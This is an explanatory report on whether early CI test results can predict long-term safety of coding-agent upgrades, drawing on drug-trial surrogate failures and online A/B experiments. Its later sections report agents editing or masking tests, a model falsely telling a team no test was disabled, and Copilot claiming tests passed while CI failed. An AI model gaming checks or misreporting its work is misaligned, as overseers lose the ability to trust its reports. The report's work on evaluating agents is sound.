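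Now compare two changes that both score 3. For the old agent, *T* = 0, so *U* must be 3 and *Y* is 6. The new agent adds a point of its own, so *U* is only 2 and *Y* is 5. In general *U* = *S* − *T*, and substituting this into the second equation gives

$$E[Y \mid S, T] = S + (S - T) = 2S - T.$$

Because *T* remains on the right-hand side, the surrogacy condition fails, even though the agent has no direct effect on safety. In the old agent's records, *Y* rises by two for each extra point of *S*, but half of that rise comes from clearer descriptions, which the new agent doesn't provide. A developer who relied on those records would forecast a gain of two when the true gain is one. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this kind of confounding makes surrogates overstate long-term effects.

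Random assignment doesn't prevent the error, because the comparison is between changes with equal scores, and the old agent needed a clearer description to reach the same score. If the developer had recorded the description's clarity and included it in *X*, the condition would hold.

The forecast in Chen's equations is too large but has the right sign, and in other cases the sign can be wrong too. Suppose *Y* = 2*U* − 0.5*S*, so that raising the score by itself slightly harms safety, perhaps because the agent adds workarounds to satisfy the checks. In the old agent's records, safety would still rise by 1.5 for each extra point of *S*, but the new agent would lower safety by half a point.

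**Effects that differ between cases.** Suppose 80 of 100 tasks change wording and the other 20 change the payment system. Wording changes are always safe, whether or not they pass CI. Payment changes are safe if they pass, and half of those that fail do harm.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes that pass | 60 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Payment changes that pass | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
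| All changes that pass | 78 | 94 |
| Harmful changes | 1 | 3 |

The new agent's pass rate rises by 16 points, but its harmful changes triple, even though passing never makes a change less safe and the agent affects safety only through CI. The harm increases because the new agent passes fewer payments tasks, where passing matters for safety. Its gains are on wording tasks, where passing makes no difference. Recording the type of task in *X* solves the problem, because the old agent's safety rates for each type then predict the new agent's three harmful changes exactly.

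A developer can look for this pattern more directly than a doctor can. A patient usually gets only one of two treatments, but both agents can attempt the same task, so the developer can see which tasks went from failing to passing. The late outcome is harder to compare because normally only one of the two agents ships. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain why even a randomised trial can't show how the two possible outcomes for the same case are related.

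A treatment can therefore improve the average outcome while harming many people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed a population in which Prentice's fourth condition holds and the treatment improves the average outcome by three percentage points. The treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and improving the surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5% of people. If an agent upgrade worked like that, the average outcome would improve while many tasks that the old agent had handled safely went wrong.

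A developer who only wants to know which agent is safer on average needs a weaker condition than Prentice's fourth. Ma and colleagues describe one proposed by Wu and co-workers. For a pass-or-fail signal, it requires that passed changes be at least as safe as failed ones for one of the agents, and that the new agent's changes be at least as safe as the old agent's both among passes and among failures. If the new agent also passes at least as often, its overall safety can't be lower. The agents in the first table don't meet this condition because 88% is less than 95%, but the developer learns the 88% only when the new agent's outcomes arrive.

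### The surrogate index

No single check covers everything that might go wrong in 90 days, so Athey and colleagues combine many early measurements into a prediction called the surrogate index. The developer starts with old records that contain both the fast signals and the matured outcomes, and fits a model *m*(*s*, *x*) of the average outcome for a change with signals *s* and task facts *x*. The next step is to give tasks at random to the old and new agents and use the model to predict an outcome for every change. The estimated effect of the upgrade is the difference between the two average predictions:

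$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,T_i=1} m(S_i, X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,T_i=0} m(S_i, X_i),$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of changes by the new and old agents.

The index is attractive because it can be more precise than an estimate from the matured outcomes alone. In Chen's simulated experiments, where only 5% to 20% of the outcomes had matured, its typical error was roughly three to five and a half times smaller when the surrogacy condition held.

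When the condition fails, an index built from the old agent's records, with pass or fail as the only signal, gives the same wrong forecast as the first table, a gain of 5.25 points. Adding outcomes from the new agent hardly helps if the data don't show which agent wrote each change. With equal numbers from both agents, 91.2% of passed changes are safe, and the index still estimates a gain of 4.7 points when the true effect is a loss of 1.4. In the setting Chen simulated, a model fitted to both groups together missed over 99% of the direct effect. Only separate safety rates for each agent would reveal the problem, and even then a damaging difference can be too small to detect.

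*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the index, and Chen adds a condition on overlap.

| Assumption | What it means for the two agents | Will a new version break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Within groups defined by *X*, nothing that affects the signals or the outcome also decides which agent gets a task | Not if the developer assigns tasks at random. It breaks if teams keep the hard tasks for the new version |
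| Surrogacy | Changes with the same signals and task facts are equally safe, whichever agent wrote them | Very likely, because a new model can make different mistakes that the checks don't cover |
| Comparability | The same signals and task facts go with the same average outcome in the old records and in the new comparison | Likely if the old records contain only earlier agents, or if the tests, reviewers or product have changed since |
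| Overlap | Both agents produce the same range of signals | Often, for example if the new version passes CI with changes far larger than any the old one got through |

Adding signals makes surrogacy more plausible because fewer of the agent's effects can bypass them all. But the added signals may not remove confounding from a hidden common cause, such as the clarity of the task. They can also reduce overlap, because a new agent is more likely to produce a combination of signal values that the old records don't contain.

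The index also needs an outcome for every task, but changes that maintainers reject have none. Chen describes the same problem with average order value, which exists only for customers who buy, and recommends a measure that covers everyone, such as revenue per customer, with zeros for those who buy nothing. For an agent, the equivalent measure is whether assigning it the task led to harm, with "no" recorded for every change that never shipped. An agent that shipped nothing would then appear perfectly safe, so the developer would also have to count finished tasks.

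Companies often use a simpler surrogate, the early effect on the same metric they want to measure later. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports that practitioners also call this a "surrogate index" and sometimes multiply it by a conversion factor. For example, a developer might estimate 90-day incidents by multiplying the first week's count. Prentice considered the medical equivalent, early deaths as a surrogate for all deaths, and found that it works only if the later death rate is the same under each treatment. An agent whose mistakes corrupt data slowly would not meet this condition, because most of its incidents would come after the first week.

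Exact surrogacy or comparability is seldom believable, but a developer can ask how large a violation would change the conclusion. *A surrogate endpoint-based provisional approval causal roadmap, illustrated by vaccine development* does this for comparability by including in the assumption a "bias function" that represents a possible difference between two studies. For the two agents, the higher pass rate stops being an improvement once the new agent's passed changes are safe at a rate 5.5 points below the old agent's. Reviewers who know both agents can more easily judge whether a drop that large is plausible than whether the rates are identical.

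### Validation across many trials

Another approach uses data from past upgrades. *Informed decision‐making* contrasts two families of methods. One combines the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome. The other examines how the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are associated. To use the second with agents, a developer needs a series of past upgrades, each tested against the previous version with randomly assigned tasks and then followed for 90 days. Each upgrade provides one pair of numbers, the change in pass rate and the change in safety.

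Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, distinguish surrogates that correlate with the outcome in individual participants from surrogates whose treatment effects predict the outcome effects across trials. Each property is usually measured with its own *R*², and one can be high while the other is low. In the first table, CI separates safe changes from harmful ones for both agents but gets the direction of the upgrade's effect wrong.

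Chen describes a simple way to turn past trials into a forecast. With one signal, the developer computes a weight

$$w = \frac{\sum_k \Delta S_k \, \Delta Y_k}{\sum_k (\Delta S_k)^2},$$

where Δ*S* and Δ*Y* are the changes in pass rate and safety in past upgrade *k*, and multiplies it by the new change in pass rate. If safety rose by 0.35 points for each point of pass rate in the past, a 15-point rise gives a forecast of 5.25 points.

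This calculation doesn't need the surrogacy condition, because the past results already include the influence of any stable direct effect or hidden common cause. In the example with *S* = *T* + *U*, a series of upgrades of different sizes would give a slope of one, the true effect, whereas the old agent's individual changes gave a slope of two. The trials have to be large, because an agent that happens to draw clearer tasks in a small trial will look better on both pass rate and safety, and a series of such accidents can resemble a real relationship.

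The main assumption is that the next upgrade is similar to the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues recommend using a prediction interval, which covers the likely result of a new, similar trial, rather than only a confidence interval for the average. Suppose a developer's forecasts for ten past upgrades were right on average, with a standard error of 0.7 points, but the true errors vary between upgrades with a standard deviation of two points. The average error is then uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, and the forecast for the next upgrade by about 4.8. The forecast gain of 5.25 points could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 10. Even this wide interval excludes the actual loss of 1.4, because it covers only upgrades like the previous ten.

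*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that neither family of methods can fully rule out the paradox, and cites a heart drug that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Agent developers also have few trials. Chen's simulations used 30 past experiments in which the surrogate was always valid, which Chen admits is more favorable than real conditions. A team releasing one major version a quarter would need seven and a half years to collect 30. Small changes to prompts or settings would supply trials much faster, but they resemble each other more than they resemble a new model. If none of the past upgrades involved training on CI results, they can't show how pass rates and safety will change together in the first version trained that way.

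## What drug trials and online experiments found when early and late results were compared

Agent developers have few past upgrades to learn from, but doctors and online platforms have compared early and late results for decades. In some of the best-known medical comparisons, patients died on drugs that had improved their test results. People who run experiments for online platforms say that such reversals are rare. Both accounts can be true because the two fields test different kinds of change and judge success differently.

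### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra, early heartbeats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with these irregular beats have almost four times the risk of dying from heart trouble, so suppressing the beats looked like a way to save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three for patients whose irregular beats were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although nobody had tested whether they prevented deaths.

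The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to the registry entry copied in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987, after an encouraging pilot study. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists the entry rules. Eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and showed at least six premature beats an hour on a portable monitor. If the heart attack was more than 90 days old, they also needed to have a heart weak enough to pump out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. The rules excluded anyone whose irregular beats caused fainting.

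Doctors then gave each patient the study drugs, looking for one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this stage and a drug had worked for 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the randomised stage, in which some received the active drug and others a placebo. Both groups therefore consisted of people whose extra beats a drug could suppress. After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

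| | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The death rate on the drugs was 2.5 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). That is about 46 extra deaths in less than a year for every thousand patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

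The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that the investigators now looked for patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias and enrolled them within 90 days of a heart attack. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The investigators stopped that part of the trial early too.

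Before CAST, drug companies' records on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients and showed no sign of the danger, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). One likely reason is that some heart-attack survivors die even without these drugs, as 3% of the placebo group did within ten months. When a patient on the drug dies, a doctor can't tell whether the drug or the damaged heart was the cause. A team that monitors an agent's releases without a comparison group has the same problem, because some changes cause incidents whether an agent or a person writes them.

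Evidence that a surrogate failed is as specific to its setting as evidence that one worked. The CAST investigators said they didn't know whether their result applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors later applied it too broadly, for example to people with stable coronary disease.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raised it by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, such as LDL, the "bad" kind. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of the drug in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After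 a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%, so both surrogates had improved. But the torcetrapib group had a 25% higher rate of major cardiovascular events than the comparison group, and a 58% higher rate of death.

The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but stopped after a median follow-up of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 1.2% of the torcetrapib group and 0.8% of the comparison group had died by then. More patients on torcetrapib also died from causes other than heart disease, with 40 such deaths compared with 20 in the comparison group.

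The randomised comparison showed that torcetrapib did more harm than good overall. But Daniel Rader pointed out in a commentary that, within the torcetrapib group, patients with a larger rise in HDL, the surrogate, had fewer major cardiovascular events. Anyone who studied only the people taking the drug could have concluded that raising HDL was protecting them.

Another early signal, blood pressure, had given some warning. Smaller trials had already shown that torcetrapib raised it, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). But the rise in blood pressure explained the deaths poorly. Patients whose systolic pressure rose by more than 2.5 points died less often (0.9%) than those with a smaller rise or none (1.5%). Researchers were still looking for the mechanism in 2025, when *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic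 and genetic data* identified 17 blood proteins through which the drug may have caused harm.

### HIV viral load

HIV research has examples of both weak and strong surrogates, and the CD4 count is a weak one. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so early trials used the count to judge treatments. Fleming and DeMets describe a review of 16 major trials that compared the count with progression to AIDS or death. The count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which treatment helped patients, but also in six of the eight in which it didn't. It was therefore right in nine of the 16 trials, little better than chance. In one large trial, immediate treatment with the drug zidovudine slowed the loss of CD4 cells, yet over three years 95 patients died in that group, compared with 76 in the group that waited for symptoms before starting treatment.

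Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, has worked much better as a surrogate. Fleming and DeMets doubted it in 1996 because the newest drugs lowered it greatly but only briefly. It has since become the standard measure. *Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs* explains that researchers must formally establish a viral measure as a surrogate before using it as a trial's main endpoint, and lists HIV suppression among the measures in use. Most HIV drug approval trials count the patients with fewer than 50 copies of the virus per millilitre, according to *Resistance Analyses of Integrase Strand Transfer Inhibitors within Phase 3 Clinical Trials*.

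This test is usually done 48 weeks after treatment starts, which partly answers the 1996 objection, since a brief drop no longer counts as success. A single reading can still mislead. *Comparing the efficacy of efavirenz and boosted lopinavir using viremia copy-years* notes that viral load can vary during treatment, for example when patients miss doses, and proposes adding it up over the whole period. Viral load is also a poor guide to side effects, so *Nevirapine-Based Regimens in HIV-Infected Antiretroviral-Naive Patients*, a review that calls viral load a globally accepted endpoint, assesses serious adverse events separately.

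Viral load is probably a good surrogate because the virus causes the disease, while premature heartbeats may only be a sign of a damaged heart. For the agent's tax fix, a nightly job that independently recalculates every customer's tax would be more like viral load than a count of passing tests is, because it measures the wrong charges directly. It still wouldn't detect a checkout outage, just as measuring viral load doesn't detect a drug's toxicity.

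### Why surrogates fail

Fleming and DeMets give four explanations for the failures. Each has a plausible counterpart in software:

| Explanation | How it might happen with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| The surrogate isn't on the causal path from the disease to the outcome | Changes with long descriptions cause fewer incidents because careful people write them. An agent that learns to write longer descriptions submits the same code |
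| The disease does harm by several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate | The agent makes fewer of the mistakes that tests catch, but slow queries and corrupted data remain as common as before |
| The treatment works by a path that the surrogate doesn't register | The agent writes code that engineers can repair faster. Outages get shorter, but test results stay the same |
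| The treatment has effects of its own, unrelated to the disease | The agent fixes the bug with a new outside library, which later introduces a security hole |

"Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?" argues that when a surrogate fails to predict the final outcome, the most plausible explanation is usually that the treatment had unintended effects. It cites an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as doctors had hoped, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality was 1% higher. In a separate trial, simvastatin, a newer drug, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol therefore correctly predicted fewer total deaths for simvastatin, but not for the earlier treatments as a group.

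A surrogate can also hide a benefit. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get dangerous infections because their white blood cells can't kill the bacteria they swallow. Researchers first planned to test interferon gamma by measuring whether it helped the cells kill bacteria, then redesigned the trial to count serious infections as well. The drug cut recurrent serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the surrogates, so under the original plan they would have missed an effective treatment. A developer who judges agents only by test results could discard one that shortens outages.

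In other cases the treatment changes how well the surrogate is measured. Fleming and DeMets worried about a trial of finasteride, a drug meant to prevent prostate cancer, because the drug affects the blood marker that prompts doctors to order a biopsy. Fewer biopsies could mean fewer recorded cancers even if just as many men had the disease. Similarly, an agent that tidies up a service's error logging could lower the error count in a canary without making the service more reliable.

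Even a large effect on a surrogate may be too brief to matter. In advanced bowel cancer, tumours shrank in 23% of patients given leucovorin with a standard drug, compared with 11% of those given the drug alone, but survival barely differed. Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates to decide which treatments to test in a large trial, then measuring the true outcome there. For agents, that would mean using CI results to choose which versions to follow for 90 days.

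### What online platforms found

*Evaluating for the long term*, published in August 2026, came out of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to use seven days of clicks, comments and return visits from an A/B test to predict how a new ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users six months later.

Most participants didn't see reversals, in which the early and late effects have opposite signs, as a common problem. They thought published work exaggerates the problem because reversals are more interesting than agreement. *Evaluating for the long term* cites some supporting evidence, including a report from Microsoft researchers who couldn't find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. The participants also found that it was often hard to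 improve on a simple surrogate, the early effect on the metric they cared about.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 200 tests of personalisation algorithms, comparing a total of 1,098 new versions with the existing product. For each version, they used a linear model to predict users' average activity over 63 days from their daily activity over the first 14. They then checked whether the prediction would have led Netflix to the same decision as the full 63 days of data, assuming it launched only versions with a positive and statistically significant effect.

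The decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Of the versions that the 14-day prediction would have launched, 79% also qualified on the 63-day data. But the prediction picked out only 65% of the versions that qualified after 63 days. These three figures fit together if about 96 of every 1,000 versions qualified, which gives roughly the following counts:

| | Launch on 63-day data | Don't launch on 63-day data |
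|---|---|---|
| Launch on 14-day prediction | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch on 14-day prediction | 34 | 887 |

The two methods lead to the same decision on 949 of the 1,000 versions, but most of those versions didn't qualify under either method. A rule that never launched anything would match the decision based on the 63-day data for 904 of the 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the 95% as agreement between statistical conclusions, which could be positive, negative or not significant. But the predicted effect was not significant for about 86.5% of versions, and the effect in the 63-day data was not significant for about 79%. The two conclusions must therefore have differed for at least about 7.5% of versions, and 95% agreement allows only 5%. The 95% makes sense only as agreement on whether to launch.

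The result is still useful for Netflix. None of the versions that the prediction would have launched had a significantly negative effect over 63 days, so its mistaken launches probably did little harm. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the good versions it missed, and shorter tests leave room for a much larger increase. The trade is less attractive for an agent that edits payment code, because one harmful release can do more harm than missing several improvements.

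Prediction was also fairly easy in this comparison, because the first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average and both measured the same kind of activity. A CI result measures something different from an incident and isn't part of the incident count.

### Where the early effect pointed the wrong way

Workshop participants said reversals are more common with changes to content quality, games that push too hard for revenue, and some pricing experiments. The best-documented cases concern content quality. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off several quality measures, including those that reduced clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active than others by most metrics and saw about 0.4% more content, but after two years they were less active.

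YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. When Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications, users spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

An experiment at Bing suggests why this happens. Microsoft deliberately worsened the search results for some users, who then worked harder to reword their searches to finish the same task. A team that counted searches as a sign of interest could have mistaken this extra work for success. Over time, those users lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

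Most of these reversals took too long to appear within Netflix's 63-day limit. One of Facebook's took a year and the other took up to two years, while YouTube's was clear only at three months.

Effects can also keep their sign but change greatly in size. When Pinterest introduced badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for predicting such changes on two long experiments on the social network WeChat, each with over a million users. The method's error from bias was on average 59.8% lower than that of two simpler methods, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay constant.

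Huang and colleagues point out that a surrogate index is usually used for a treatment that ends, such as a job-training course, while a product change keeps affecting users after the test. Released code also keeps running, and may not run on a leap day until the tenth week.

The size of a test affects which early signal works best. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, studied 307 tests at Google and defined the quality of a signal as

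$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise}/\text{signal}}}.$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation, across experiments, between the true effects on the early signal and on the long-term outcome. *Noise* is the variance of the error in measuring the early effect, and *signal* is the variance of the true early effect across experiments. Suppose early incidents have a *ρ* of 0.9 but are so rare that noise is three times the signal, which gives a quality of 0.45. Error rates have a *ρ* of 0.6, but their noise is 0.44 times the signal, so their quality is 0.5 and they are the better choice. With ten times as much data, the noise falls to a tenth. Quality then rises to 0.79 for early incidents and 0.59 for error rates, so early incidents become the better choice.

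### Why the two fields disagree

People retell some results far more often than others. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, a 2025 review on a subject far from cardiology, still cites as warnings CAST and a trial in which fluoride made bones denser but increased fractures. Fleming and DeMets chose many of their examples because the surrogate had failed. But medicine's problem goes beyond a few famous cases. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* concludes that candidate surrogates usually work for predicting individual patients' outcomes, but less often for predicting treatment effects. The public evidence for the platforms' optimism is also thin. The workshop's participants agreed that little systematic evidence on how effects change over time has been published, so readers have to rely largely on the participants' recollections.

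The changes under test also differ. A new drug can affect organs unrelated to the disease, while most A/B tests make a small adjustment to a product that already works. In both fields, the effects of familiar changes are safer to predict than those of new ones. Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, which had been studied in long trials, but not for new classes of drug. The workshop's participants thought that surrogates work only among similar experiments, and that the simple early effect may be a poor predictor when a company launches a new product or radically changes an old one.

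Early stopping distorts evidence from platforms more than evidence from medicine. Doctors stopped CAST because patients were dying, so they already knew the late outcome. Platforms often stop a test because its early results are bad, so they never learn what the late result would have been. If YouTube had ended its experiment when watch time fell in the third week, it would have recorded an ordinary failure and missed the reversal. The long experiments that companies can study are therefore mostly those with acceptable early results, and reversals from bad to good are especially likely to be missing.

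Platforms mostly check whether an early result leads to the same decision as the late one, which the workshop's participants acknowledged may be easier than predicting the size of an effect. Pinterest's badges pass this test because their effect was positive both early and late, although the early figure was almost three times too large. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) applied a more demanding test to 123 past Netflix experiments. It estimated the total long-term gain from everything a given rule would have launched, so a large mistake counted for more than a small one. This suits agents better than counting agreements, because one leaked customer database does more harm than many cosmetic bugs.

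### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Medicine is the easier case in one important way, because a drug's molecule stays the same from trial to trial. A coding agent can change after every round of training, and if CI results are the reward, each change makes it better at getting good CI results. Doctors in CAST did a mild version of this when they tried drugs on each patient, from a fixed set of three, until one suppressed the extra beats. Training searches through far more possible behaviours, and some may improve the signal in ways that no earlier agent used. One workshop participant described people doing something similar by sending notifications every seven days to raise a seven-day engagement figure. A surrogate that worked for earlier agents may therefore fail sooner than the medical record suggests.

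Software has other advantages over drugs. A team can often revert a bad change within minutes, while nobody could undo the deaths in CAST. This makes an early mistake less harmful if somebody notices it and reverting can undo the harm. Restoring the old tax code stops new wrong charges, but it doesn't refund customers or correct a tax return the shop has already filed. Engineers can also read the code and rerun it, so they have a better chance of finding the cause of a failure than the researchers who were still looking for torcetrapib's mechanism after 18 years.

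Software companies can also run far more experiments. Large platforms run at least 10,000 a year, whereas the torcetrapib trial needed 15,067 patients and well over a year to test one drug. Such a company could follow a random sample of experiments for longer to learn how often early and late results disagree, including for changes that looked bad at first.

Agent developers get only part of this advantage, because Netflix randomises users and a comparison of agents has to randomise tasks. Even if a million users test a change, the result is only one observation of the agent that wrote it. Some harms also spread from one group of users to the other. If a new version corrupts a database that everyone shares, customers on the old version suffer too, and the comparison shows no difference.

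A developer therefore needs more changes to detect a smaller difference between agents. Suppose 3% of the old agent's changes cause an incident within 90 days and 4% of the new agent's do. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the developer would need about 5,300 changes from each agent, which would take a team that ships a thousand changes a year more than ten years. To detect a difference as large as the one in CAST, 7.7% against 3.0%, the developer would need only about 360 from each.

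## Continuous-integration checks as evidence of safety

CI gives a result for every change an agent proposes, and code-hosting sites such as GitHub show it as a green tick or a red cross next to the pull request. A green tick covers several kinds of check, and passing any of them supports a much narrower conclusion than "safe to ship".

### One change through the pipeline

When the agent opens its pull request for the tax fix, the CI system copies the proposed code to a clean machine and typically runs the quickest checks first.

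The build step installs the libraries that the code depends on and turns the code into a program that can run. A pass shows that both actions work with the installed versions of the libraries. It doesn't show that the program behaves correctly, since code that charges every customer double can still build.

Static checks read code without running it. A type checker would reject the fix if the agent had passed an address to a function that expects an amount, and a security scanner looks for patterns known to be dangerous. A pass means that these tools found none of the problems they look for. For the errors it covers, a type checker can give a stronger guarantee than any test, because it applies to every possible order. But it would miss an agent confusing the price before tax with the price after tax, because both are amounts.

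Unit tests run one small piece of code on inputs someone chose. The agent's own test creates an order for 100 euros, changes the address once and checks that the tax is 20 euros. A pass shows that the function returned 20 for that order, but not what happens when the customer changes the address twice or moves the delivery to a country with a different tax rate.

Integration tests run several parts of the shop together. A script fills a basket, changes the address, pays through a simulated payment service and compares the stored total with the expected one. A pass shows that the parts work together for those purchases. The test database may hold fifty orders while the real one holds forty million, so a query that is slow on the real database can still pass the test.

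Engineers often keep a regression test for each bug they have fixed, to catch later changes that break something that used to work. Code that passes these tests preserves the behaviour those engineers thought to record. If nobody wrote a test for the code that prepares the quarterly tax return, the agent can break it and still pass every check.

A pass on *n* tests therefore establishes that

$$A_i\big(c(x_i, E)\big) \text{ is true for } i = 1, \dots, n,$$

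where *c*(*xᵢ*, *E*) is what the changed code does with input *xᵢ* in the test environment *E*, and *Aᵢ* is the condition that test *i* checks. The agent's claim covers every order that customers place in production over 90 days. Suppose the fix goes wrong for one order in 2,000. Two hundred tests built from randomly chosen orders would miss the fault about 90% of the time, but 30,000 real orders would produce about 15 wrong charges. Engineers do better than random when they pick inputs they distrust, but that doesn't help with cases nobody thought of.

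### Tests the agent can see, edit or write

An agent can usually read the project's tests before it starts, which helps it learn what the maintainers expect but also lets it write code that works for the tested inputs and little else. It can often edit the tests too. Sometimes it has to, because a correct change to a tax calculation, for example, also changes the expected totals in old tests. A reviewer then has to work out whether the agent corrected the expected total or copied its own wrong answer into the test.

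Agents commonly edit existing tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. Among Codex's fixes that changed tests, 52% adapted existing ones, for example by updating expected outputs, though most of these came from one project. Agents also edit the configuration that controls CI. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) found that maintainers merge pull requests with these configuration changes only slightly less often than others.

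A test suite can also pass because someone has disabled the failing test. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario in which the first CI run shows 12 passes and one failure. A scripted colleague then adds a configuration file, labelled as diagnostics, that disables the failing test, and the next run shows 12 passes. The model under test, gpt-oss-120b, saw both results and the file's name but never opened the file. It told the team that no test was disabled and that it planned to merge. The drop from 13 tests to 12 should have prompted it to investigate.

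The same thing could happen when a team asks agents to repair failing CI runs. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates such agents, which mask some of the defects that tests have detected. In the simulation, for a team with a strong test suite, the masking did more damage than the agents' extra tests prevented, because a strong suite detects more defects for the agents to mask. This result depends on the assumed masking rate.

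Hidden tests avoid these problems because an agent can't tailor its code to tests it can't read or change. Benchmarks routinely use them, and a company can make some of its own tests inaccessible to the agent. But hidden tests may still check too little. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the share was 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

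The value of tests written after the change as evidence depends heavily on who writes them. An agent that misread the bug report will probably build the same misreading into its test. For a bug fix, a simple safeguard is to run the new test on the old code. If the test passes there too, it doesn't detect the bug. Someone who didn't write the fix can check more thoroughly by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and examining every difference in the results.

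### Flaky tests and checks bypassed at merge

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even when the code hasn't changed. For example, it may depend on random values or on a file left behind by another test. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a case study of the cloud software OpenStack, cites earlier findings that 16% of Google's tests showed some flakiness and that flaky tests in industrial CI took at least 2.5% of developers' productive time.

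Even rare false alarms add up. If each of a suite's 400 tests fails without cause once in a thousand runs, about a third of suite runs will fail on good code. Teams therefore rerun failed suites, which lets some faulty code pass. Suppose the tax fix has a timing fault that makes one test fail in 30% of runs. If the team allows up to three attempts, the change will pass 97% of the time, and the fault will reach customers. A developer who uses CI results as training labels should keep the result of every attempt, because the last result alone can hide intermittent faults like this one.

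Agents may be making flaky tests more common. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that a static analysis flagged 43.5% of agents' tests as possibly flaky, compared with 30.1% of humans'. Agents' tests more often relied on non-deterministic values (5.2% against 3.1%) and on reading or writing files (4.4% against 3.5%). The analysis detects risky patterns, so many of the flagged tests may be reliable in practice.

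Maintainers can also merge a change regardless of its CI results. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, examined 6,819 merged pull requests by agents. No checks had run on 19.1% of those from occasional contributors and 11.2% of those from core developers. The failure rates were 20.0% and 16.5%. In one Microsoft project, Copilot reported that all tests were passing while CI was still failing. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing. The developer may have had a good reason, since some failures are unrelated to the change under review.

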